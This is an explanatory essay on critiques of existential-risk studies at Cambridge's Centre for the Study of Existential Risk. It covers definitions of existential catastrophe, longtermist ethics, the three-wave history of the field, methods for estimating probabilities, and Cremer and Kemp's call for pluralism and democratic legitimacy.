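# Pluralism, democratic legitimacy and justice in Cambridge's existential-risk research

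## Existential risk, longtermism and the Cambridge centre

Existential risk studies is the academic study of how humanity might go extinct or suffer a global catastrophe. The field took shape in the first decade of this century, and its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of its own researchers, including a group at Cambridge, argue that it relies on a narrow set of values and a few very rich donors, and that decisions about humanity's survival belong to a much wider public.

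The Cambridge group works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal, set up the centre in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. CSER states on its *About us* page that it aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Since 2023 it has been part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER's Oxford counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led until it closed in April 2024.

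Much of the field's money and many of its staff have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good. The movement's main funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, founded by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The critics' best-known text is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Cremer then worked at the Oxford institute and Kemp at CSER, so the dispute was never simply between the two universities. Kemp has since published *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse. SJ Beard, a philosopher at CSER, co-edited *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) and wrote its opening chapter, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, with Emile Torres, another critic of the field. Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves of research: one that grew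 out of transhumanism, one that effective altruists and longtermists shaped after 2009, and a recent one that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They add that many scholars have moved between waves without feeling that they had changed their minds.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, CSER's submission to a UK parliamentary committee, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues report that key works set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity or, in lower versions, at ten million deaths. The Black Death qualifies. Existential risk is harder to define, because almost everyone who uses the term includes more than extinction.

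Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning. It sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom named four ways this could happen. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity, a stage at which technology has transformed what people are. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives, but as a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value. One of his examples of a crunch is a world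 government, controlled by a religious or ecological movement, that permanently stops technological progress. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

Eleven years later the wording had changed a little and the typology a good deal. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a threat either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of "desirable future development". The yardstick is now "technological maturity", by which he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level that anyone could feasibly achieve. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. His four classes of existential catastrophe follow from it:

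- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or "plateau" at a level far below maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right. One example is a rich future full of machines that have no conscious experience.
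- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good order and later loses its prospects for ever.

"Humanity" in this list includes any intelligent life that descends from us, not only *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom thinks it need not be a catastrophe if a better successor replaced our species, but that permanently preventing that change might be one.

Bostrom calls the criteria for extinction and stagnation purely descriptive, since an observer could check them without deciding what is good, and he concedes that flawed realisation and ruination need a value judgement. The first two criteria are worded descriptively, but stagnation is on the list because of the value judgement that mature technology could be used to create "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, though he expects it usually would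 be.

Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition and dropped the reference to technological maturity. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, which can take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia. Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, nonetheless treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for the same broad class of beings, and that extinction destroys potential anyway. How far the two definitions agree depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be.

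Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Their definition responds to a case in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss of potential was not permanent, so on Bostrom's definition it seems that no existential catastrophe occurred, even though the takeover is the kind of event that the concept should cover.

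Greaves makes this exact. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where α is some large fraction; she thinks 90% or 50% would be reasonable. Suppose that extinction scores 0 and humanity's prospects before the takeover score 100. If the regime leaves a 1% chance of full recovery and is otherwise worth nothing, the expected value after the takeover is 1. The takeover has cost 99 points out of 100, so it counts. If the last chance of escape later disappears, the remaining point goes too, and that is a second existential catastrophe. Greaves herself prefers a refinement of the formula. As it stands, merely *discovering* that a regime is permanent would count as a catastrophe, because the news lowers the expected value, so she would calculate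 from what C would bring about and leave out what C is evidence of.

Cremer and Kemp describe a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. This example shows how the definitions differ more clearly than a dictatorship does. Suppose also that nobody in this world ever dies in a catastrophe. This future is a crunch under Bostrom's 2002 scheme and a plateau, a form of permanent stagnation, under his 2013 scheme. He ranks stagnation as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction.

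This follows from Bostrom's own figures. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years come to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. If future minds run on computers and spread through the reachable universe, he puts the lower bound at 10<sup>52</sup> lives. The sustainable world would then contain one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of the possible lives, which is almost the same as none.

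The answer is less clear under the other definitions. Under Ord's, it depends on whether humanity's potential includes expansion and enhancement. Under the expected-value definition, it depends on V, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" is whatever we care about. Someone who values equality and security more than the number of people may therefore find that very little has been lost. Greaves suggests that settling space could be enormously good without the failure ever to settle it being a catastrophe, because that failure is not an event. An event that made settlement far less likely could still count as a catastrophe.

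The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has not settled on one definition of existential risk. Avin and colleagues gave Parliament Bostrom's 2013 definition, which includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, while CSER's stated aim mentions only extinction and civilisational collapse.

### The ethical views behind the definitions

Whether the sustainable world is a disaster or a success depends on ethics. Cremer and Kemp argue that three related views, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", dominate the field.

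Transhumanism is the view that it would be good for humans to become, or be succeeded by, technologically enhanced beings. Its defenders start from the limits biology sets on how long we live, how well we think and how much well-being we can feel. Technology might raise these limits, and transhumanists think the resulting lives would be better than ours. If so, a society that never pursues enhancement misses out on something of great value, even if its members are content. But one can accept that an enhancement is good for the person who wants it and still deny that humanity has failed if it never enhances itself.

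Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act maximises total well-being, regardless of who has it or when. This includes the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. Bostrom illustrates what the view implies about extinction with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and history might run for another billion years. The moral premises of this reasoning are contested. On "person-affecting" views an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and Greaves notes that it is much less clear on such views how bad extinction would be. On views that give strong priority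 to relieving suffering, extinction may not be bad at all.

Longtermism is the more modest claim that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its premises are that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them, and that our actions now can affect their lives. Concern for later generations is old, and Cremer and Kemp do not object to it. Longtermism does not require total utilitarianism, since a duty to descendants or a wish to pass on what earlier generations built could also support it.

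Strong longtermism goes further and holds that the long-run future is the overriding consideration in many decisions. The usual argument multiplies the number of future lives by a small reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe. On the cautious figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a project that cut that risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would save 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives in expectation. Bostrom concludes that such a project is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. If the future is large enough, almost nothing that benefits only people alive today can match that value. Bostrom offers the priority for existential safety as a rule of thumb and says explicitly that there are other moral ends. But the argument works only if one can add lives together, count possible people the same as actual people, and trust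 a probability that nobody can measure.

The two sides are closer on extinction than this suggests. Bostrom lists several non-utilitarian reasons to prevent existential catastrophe, including a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us and loyalty to the shared project of human history. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories should care about extinction, but they deny that the same theories support strong longtermism, and call the non-utilitarian case for it weak "for now". As stated, these two reasons for preventing extinction give little reason to call the sustainable world a catastrophe, because in that world the human project continues and the chain of generations is unbroken.

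### Who takes part, who decides, who is harmed

The Cambridge critics often ask for pluralism, democratic legitimacy and justice together. In their evidence to Parliament, Avin and colleagues raise all three under the heading of global justice. But a project can meet one of these demands while failing the others.

A field is pluralist if it includes several values, methods and disciplines and none of them dominates the rest. The evidence to Parliament accordingly recommends dialogue among groups with different conceptions of ethics. Democratic legitimacy is the right to decide for others that comes from a procedure in which those affected have a fair say. For the CSER researchers, justice concerns who causes a danger and who bears it. They give the example of climate change, where the parties face different risks and contribute unequally to the hazard, which leaves open who should carry the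 burden of prevention. They also hold that injustice itself raises the risk by worsening conflict and hampering efforts to respond.

A government considering whether to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might include climate modellers, farmers, theologians and committed opponents in its research programme. The research would be pluralistic, but the decision would lack democratic legitimacy if the cabinet then went ahead without asking anyone else. A fair referendum of all the world's adults could provide that legitimacy and still produce an unjust result, if the majority chose a scheme that moved drought onto one poor region. A small committee of experts could share out the burdens more fairly than the voters did, but it would have no right to impose its plan. People not yet born complicate all of this, since no vote can include them. Avin and colleagues count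 them among those who cannot demand justice for themselves, and point to CSER's proposal for a parliamentary group on future generations.

Bostrom responds to the democratic worry by arguing that if public policy should come from informed deliberation among everyone with a stake, the result would favour reducing existential risk, because most people would plausibly come to support it. This forecast is easy to believe for extinction but much less so for permanent stagnation, because the deliberators would have to agree that a sustainable but stagnant world is a disaster. A critic who cares about legitimacy would want the deliberation to take place even if the forecast were certain, since predicting how people would vote does not give anyone the authority to act for them.

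## Cambridge arguments before 2021

Insiders had criticised existential risk studies before Cremer and Kemp did. By the end of 2020, Beard and Torres had written a history that treated the field's founding values as one option among several. Beard and two colleagues had reviewed the probabilities quoted by the field's members, and Cremer, in Oxford, had published an essay on conformity among effective altruists.

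### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres released their history in 2020, four years before it appeared in the anthology. Torres also contributed to early drafts of *Democratising Risk*. Beard and Torres borrow the idea of a paradigm, a set of concepts and practices that a group of researchers shares, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. They distinguish paradigms, or "waves", by how researchers define key terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks and what methods they use.

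The title *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* comes from Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that wars, epidemics and the like were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not much changed the total of human suffering or happiness or determined the fate of the species. Beard and Torres repeat the phrase near their opening and ask how people who have known only ripples could understand a tidal wave, let alone stop one. Bostrom could share this worry about knowledge. An ethical objection to the word "mere" comes later in the chapter, from Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and public policy researcher. In her view, an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to the people who lived through it or died in it, not because of the loss of possible future lives. A plague that killed half of humanity would then be bad for the same reason as extinction.

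The techno-utopian wave begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper and is based on transhumanism and total utilitarianism. The technologies that might bring about a posthuman future, such as gene editing and advanced AI, might also kill everyone. Giving them up would mean giving up on that future, so the wave's members set out to study how to develop them safely. They borrowed methods from the scientists who had warned about nuclear war, who traced a chain of events from one trigger to its result. For example, bombs start firestorms, soot blocks the sun, and crops fail. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach" because it sorts risks by cause, and they doubt that it suits disasters with many interacting causes.

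Members of this wave also used arguments that need almost no data. The philosopher John Leslie gave the fullest defence of the "doomsday argument". Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. The argument assumes that you are a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of being among the first 100 billion is then one half if the final total is 200 billion, but one in a thousand if it is 100 trillion. Your early position is therefore 500 times more likely under the smaller total, so the end of humanity looks closer than you had thought.

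Beard and Torres object to this wave mostly on strategic grounds. They write that most people will conclude that the field is absurd if its aim is to subjugate nature and create some 10<sup>46</sup> future people. They add that the wave's values kept it focused on a few technological risks and made cooperation with outsiders harder. They acknowledge that unpopular values do not make the wave's claims false.

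Effective altruists, who shaped the next wave, choose problems differently, by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one is. A smaller risk can therefore take priority over a larger one. Beard and Torres use this test to explain why many longtermists put AI first, because few people were working on it and progress seemed possible, so extra effort would achieve more there, whether or not AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Belonging to this wave does not require a commitment to transhumanism, but its members rely heavily on expected value and on Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and so lets them put a number on any event, however little they know about it.

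Beard and Torres thought that a large portion of the field's scholars at the time, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions, but they gave no count. They also suggested that critics might have kept quiet for fear that money would go elsewhere. They admitted that such claims are hard to verify and declined to vouch for the one case they cited.

The third wave, which one might call the systems wave, treats catastrophe as emerging from complex systems with feedback loops. An early example is a 2014 paper by the risk scholar Seth Baum and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh, who combined existential risk with research on "planetary boundaries", the limits within which the Earth's environment remains safe for humanity. CSER contributed a classification in 2018, in which Shahar Avin and his colleagues ask which critical system a threat would break,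 how the damage would spread worldwide and why people would fail to prevent it. Others built frameworks on vulnerability and exposure.

Kuhlemann, also part of this wave, distinguishes "sexy" risks from "unsexy" ones. Asteroid strikes and hostile AI are sexy because they arrive suddenly and fit within a single discipline. Technological risks such as hostile AI also appeal to people's pride in human ingenuity. Soil erosion, freshwater scarcity and overpopulation are unsexy because they build up slowly, cut across disciplines and come from ordinary people having children and earning a living. She thinks the field has studied almost nothing but sexy risks.

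Researchers in the systems wave share no single set of beliefs, but Beard and Torres see the clearest sign of a new paradigm in the growing number who reject, or at least do not accept, the duty to maximise future value. They also describe a replacement for "importance" that they consider more descriptive. It ranks risks by how many people and generations they would affect, how soon they would arrive and whether civilisation can avoid facing them. Climate change ranks above self-replicating nanobots because it is already happening. The ranking still depends on a value judgement, since someone has to decide how much weight to give harm to later generations, and the waves disagree about that.

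### Succession or coexistence

Beard and Torres say they do not mean that each wave replaced the last, and their own dates support this. Baum and Handoh's paper came out a year before Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition, which belongs to the effective altruist wave. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published a computer model of interacting global trends in 1972, thirty years before Bostrom's paper. Beard and Torres's account of the systems wave also includes Bostrom's 2019 classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities, although they think he still looks at the world hazard by hazard.

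Researchers also moved between institutions. In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with a written summary, Beard describes reading Parfit, taking a post in population ethics at Bostrom's Oxford institute and applying from there to CSER. CSER is the hardest centre to classify, because Beard and Torres list it among those that effective altruism helped to found, but its staff then produced one of the systems wave's main frameworks.

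So the scheme sorts papers better than it sorts people, institutions or years. It is also unclear whether the waves are compatible. Beard and Torres hope in their introduction that readers will see them as complementary perspectives on a common problem, but in their conclusion they call the two dominant ones "in many ways incompatible". Both descriptions may be right, the first about methods and the second about values. A researcher can use both a systems model and an expected-value calculation, but cannot both count and not count the people who would never exist.

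Their last worry is about who does the research. They describe the field as overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied and English-speaking, and concentrated in a few wealthy universities, and add that they both fit part of that profile. They expect a more varied field to consider a wider range of ethical views. Their one piece of quantitative evidence is a 2015 reanalysis of 40 studies, which found that men preferred utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas more strongly than women did. This is thin support, because a general difference between men and women is weak evidence about those who choose to study extinction.

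### Where the probabilities come from

A researcher's assumptions should matter most where evidence is scarce, as it is for human extinction, which nobody has ever observed. Beard had been working on this problem for some years with Thomas Rowe. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, compiled an annotated list of published probability claims and suggested better practices. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) published the full review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, which examined 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They read "existential" broadly and included estimates for civilisational collapse and other major catastrophes, so the numbers do not all refer to the same kind of event. They also assessed only likelihood, not severity.

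They graded the methods behind the claims on a four-point scale from Very Low to High. "Rigour" is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and "uncertainty" is how well it handles and reports doubt. "Accessibility" is whether a small research group could apply it. "Utility" is whether the results help with policy and communication. Beard and colleagues call the exercise informal, and these are their grades:

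| Method | What researchers do | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason without data on a specific risk, as in the doomsday argument | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Toy models | Extrapolate from past events with a simple pattern | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Map the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
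| Bayesian networks | Map causes that depend on one another | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Rework existing climate, pandemic or asteroid models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Give one person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many people's judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Average, with more weight on better-rated judges | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
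| Enhanced solicitation | Train experts, or have them compare reasons and revise | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Analytical arguments, toy models and individual opinion are the three methods that almost anyone can use, and none of them scores above Low/Medium on any other criterion.

Of the 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues accept expert opinion in principle, since other sciences use it successfully, but they object to opinions given without clear reasoning. One of their examples is CSER's own Martin Rees, who had put the chance of civilisation surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres consider this figure "of little scientific or academic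 value", though they grant that it drew attention to the subject.

Researchers who calculated risks could still disagree. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a toy model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Fouchier applied the same model to the same risk, and his estimate differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues were most troubled that existential risk researchers kept citing badly executed estimates when better ones existed. For example, researchers in the field widely cite Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. In the body of the article, Beard and colleagues argue from examples like this one and do not count citations, so their word "frequently" is a judgement from long reading. They attribute much of the problem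 to authors protecting their reputations, because admitting uncertainty makes an author look less credible and setting out the reasoning gives others something to attack.

They still thought the field needed numbers to set priorities and compare risks. They recommended more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. They also wanted authors to state their confidence separately from the probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

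The findings of Beard and colleagues lead towards the argument that hidden values distort the estimates, though they do not make that claim themselves. In most sciences, evidence soon outweighs a poor starting guess. In existential-risk research, they point out, evidence is so sparse that the starting guess carries disproportionate weight. Asking more experts may not help. Suppose that each expert's estimate is the true value, plus an error *b* that the whole group shares, plus a personal error. If the personal errors are independent, averaging over more experts shrinks the effect of those errors towards zero but leaves *b* unchanged.

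Expected-value reasoning then magnifies any remaining error. Bostrom's example is a project that saves a hundred million lives in expectation through a tiny cut in the risk. If the estimated cut falls by seven orders of magnitude, the gap in the influenza case, the project saves ten lives in expectation. It therefore matters a great deal who the experts are and what they have in common.

### Cremer on agreement among effective altruists

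Cremer addressed that question in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020), an essay on the movement's online forum that drew on her experience of effective altruism between 2015 and 2020. Effective altruists use "value alignment" to mean sharing their outlook, not the alignment of AI. Cremer searched the movement's public documents for a definition and found none, although some warned against letting in people who were not value-aligned.

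Her argument starts from the sensible premise that effective altruists want the most good from each dollar and hour, and that people who agree work together quickly. So leaders hire and fund people who think as they do. Many of those people move between the organisations that give money and the ones that receive it, which makes the top of the movement more uniform still. Members also admire intelligence and defer to leaders whom they consider exceptionally clever, so anyone who questions a leader's puzzling decision risks being thought not to have understood it. Small disagreements are welcome and reassure everyone that criticism works, but deep ones carry penalties, and the people who hold them leave or never join. Members trust one another above outside experts, so correction from outside does not make up for the loss, and all of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

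Cremer thought the result was a group that makes mistakes and cannot notice them. She was especially concerned about beliefs that members have not examined or do not know are assumptions. Her examples include transhumanism, the value of technological progress and the idea that change comes through elites.

Cremer cited surveys of effective altruists from 2014 to 2019 in which 64% to 81% favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Among professional philosophers, the share was 23%, while 25% leaned towards duty-based ethics, compared with at most 4% of effective altruists. Cremer saw two possible explanations. Either consequentialism is correct and effective altruists are better at seeing it, or something like selection or groupthink produces the agreement. Selection alone seems enough to explain it, since a movement devoted to doing the most good will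 attract people who already judge acts by their results, but even without groupthink its members would share blind spots.

Cremer conceded that the data were sparse and that she did not know how far the mechanism operated. She reported that other members shared her worries but had kept silent for fear of losing respect or funding. Beard and Torres had raised the same suspicion. Readers cannot check it from either text, which is a weakness, though one would expect little public evidence if the suspicion were true.

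She asked effective altruists to define value alignment and to study how much of it is useful, since too much disagreement can also cripple a group. She also wanted them to treat the movement's goal as still unknown and try to improve their chance of identifying the right one, which calls for slow academic work and people with other beliefs.

Several commenters on the forum accepted parts of Cremer's criticism, including the charge that members trusted their peers' amateur investigations too readily. Others thought the movement had become better at correcting itself. One compared it to a young company, for which being slow is a greater danger than being wrong. On peer review, a commenter cited David Roodman's re-examination of research on prison and crime. Roodman found fatal flaws in about half of the best studies, but journals repeatedly rejected his paper. Holden Karnofsky, the funder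 who described the case, blamed academia's preference for novelty. The example supports working outside journals in some cases, but Roodman was carefully checking other people's work, a habit Cremer wanted to protect.

Cremer had written that a movement claiming to act on behalf of humanity "must answer to humanity". In the most interesting reply, a commenter disputed this premise, saying that longtermists were closer to an interest group that speaks up for the future. Since they did not decide what would happen, the commenter argued, efficiency could reasonably come before diversity, and almost every ethical theory favours reducing existential risk anyway. That last claim is harder to defend when existential risk includes permanent stagnation. The comparison with an interest group depends on somebody else having the power to say no. An ordinary lobby has rivals and has to persuade officials,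 whereas a movement that supplies much of a research field's money and staff meets far less resistance inside that field.

CSER's proposal for a parliamentary group on future generations fits the interest-group model better. Such a group did form, as the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. These informal groups let members of both Houses and several parties hold meetings and publish reports, but they cannot pass or block laws. Future people gained advocates, while the elected government and Parliament kept the power to decide. The advocates still have to decide what future people would want, and someone who hopes for 10<sup>52</sup> digital minds would ask Parliament for different things than someone who hopes for a sustainable Earth.

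## The 2021 paper: whose values define an existential risk

Cremer and Kemp posted *Democratising Risk* on 28 December 2021 to SSRN, an online archive where scholars share papers, often before journal publication. Cremer's forum essay had described how members of a movement come to agree with one another, and the new paper dealt with how such agreement affects research. If a field bases its definition of existential risk on a small group's values, they influence which dangers it studies and which remedies it recommends, and people who reject those values have to live with the results.

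### The techno-utopian approach as an "ideal type"

Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as three linked beliefs. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, chiefly because posthumans would live longer and richer lives than ours. Losing that future, or the capacity to reach it, would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity therefore has an overwhelming duty to prevent that loss, by exceptional measures if necessary.

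Transhumanism makes the future lives both better and more numerous, because minds that run on computers could far outnumber biological people. Total utilitarianism adds up the value of those lives, treating people as "containers" of value, and strong longtermism puts the sum ahead of the interests of people alive today. The argument depends on every one of these views. For example, someone who sees no loss in a person never coming to exist would not consider an empty galaxy a loss.

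Cremer and Kemp call the package an ideal type, a simplified model of what varied cases have in common, and do not claim that every author accepts all of it. They compare it to capitalism, which we recognise in countries with very different economies. This is a fair way to describe a school of thought, but it makes it harder to tell which authors a criticism applies to. Ord, for instance, leaves technological maturity out of his definition. He also accepts some spending on large catastrophes that would not themselves be existential, because they could make an existential one more likely. Cremer and Kemp grant that each objection applies only to texts that rely on the element it targets. Readers therefore have to check the charges author by author, and most of the evidence in the paper concerns Bostrom and Ord.

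Cremer and Kemp counted citations to show that the approach dominates the field. By May 2021 Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them on Google Scholar, while a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which analyses catastrophes through hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures, had 24. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers came out sixteen and five years earlier, and scholars also cite work they disagree with. Better evidence is that the best-selling books on the subject, including Ord's *The Precipice* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, share much of the vision, and that the alternative frameworks Cremer and Kemp found did not offer their own definition of existential risk.

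In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Emile Torres proposed a broader label in *The TESCREAL bundle*. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence), cosmism (here, the hope of spreading enhanced minds through space), rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace all seven to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that the bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. Cremer and Kemp's label covers beliefs, so a reader can check whether a paper's argument needs total utilitarianism. TESCREAL covers movements with overlapping members and a common ancestry, so it includes an effective altruist who buys malaria nets but has no beliefs about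 posthumans. It is therefore more useful for explaining who influences whom, and less useful for judging whether a particular claim is true.

### How many people share these values

Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold this combination of views. Like Cremer's essay, they rely on the share of philosophers who identify with consequentialism, which they give as 23.6%. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and only some utilitarians are total utilitarians, so total utilitarians must be a smaller share. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

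Neither number is strong evidence that a view is unrepresentative. No moral theory came close to a majority among the philosophers, so by this standard they are all unrepresentative. The transhumanist survey was already 14 years old and covered only people who had joined one organisation. A belief can be common among people who would never join a society devoted to it. Many people who have never heard the word "transhumanism" might accept a drug that doubled their healthy lifespan. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how much of the public would accept some or all of transhumanism's premises.

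The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran the survey behind the 23.6%, repeated it in 2020. This time 30.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32.1% duty-based ethics and 37.0% virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Respondents could now endorse more than one theory, so the rise may reflect little change in opinion. Consequentialism remains a respected minority view among philosophers.

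In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked British and American participants to consider a version of Parfit's comparison between peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between peace and the 80% catastrophe. When the researchers described a long future that would be better than today in every way, the share rose to about three quarters. Cremer and Kemp cite this work as evidence that the answers depend heavily on framing. It also suggests that some of the disagreement with longtermists is about facts, because people who doubt that the future will be good have less reason to regret losing it.

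Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *How Important is the End of Humanity?*, surveyed people in the United States and China. Respondents wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but ranked it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to reach about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. These results fit Cremer and Kemp's picture better than either of their own surveys does. But they cover only two countries, and Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation as well as polls.

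One of their arguments overreaches. They write that techno-utopia offers pleasurable, often virtual experiences, in which purpose, virtue, love and justice have no central role. But a few pages earlier they explain that total utilitarians can define well-being in several ways, including as a list of goods worth having whether or not they bring pleasure. A total utilitarian whose list included love and purpose would want a galaxy full of both. Their point about justice is stronger, because total utilitarianism gives no intrinsic weight to how well-being is distributed.

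An uncommon view may be correct, as opposition to slavery was when only a minority held it. Cremer and Kemp agree that how representative a view is has no bearing on whether it is true. Their argument is based on uncertainty. Philosophers have not settled which moral theory is right, and every theory has implications that strike most people as wrong, so it is risky for a whole field to rely on a single one. Experts may reject the public's intuitions, but they need strong arguments to do so.

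Some longtermists have tried to account for moral uncertainty by multiplying the value that each theory assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is right, then adding the results. Cremer and Kemp object that total utilitarianism tends to dominate the sum once the future population is large enough. Suppose that a committee is 99% confident that only the eight billion people alive today count, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism with a future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives. The first view contributes about 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> lives to the sum and the second contributes 10<sup>50</sup>, so the committee reaches the same conclusion as if it had considered only total utilitarianism. The method also assumes that a life is the same unit of value in both theories, which is part of what they disagree about.

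Cremer and Kemp also call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has power to make decisions and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. The field meets the second condition because it is so concentrated in a few universities. It is harder to establish that its researchers have power. Cremer and Kemp point out that a report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, that Boris Johnson mentioned Ord when he was British prime minister, and that a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passes researchers' advice to the British government. These examples show that researchers have access to people who make decisions, but not that they have the power to decide. The examples do answer the objection that this is only scholarship, since the researchers want governments to act on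 their conclusions.

### Safety now and values later

The field could try to escape these objections by leaving open what a good future is. Ord does something like this. He takes humanity's potential to be the whole set of futures open to it. He proposes that we first reduce existential risk to a minimum, a condition he calls "existential security", and only then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential consists of.

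Cremer and Kemp think Ord has the order wrong. He defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, so finding the risks requires knowing what that potential is, but he puts the discussion that would settle this last. For the same reason, nobody could tell when humanity had reached existential security and the discussion could start.

They accept part of the obvious reply. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many futures that somebody might reasonably prefer. Most people would therefore agree to avoid extinction, whatever else they value. People can work to prevent extinction without agreeing on which futures are best, but they need a view on that when they have to give up some things they value to keep others.

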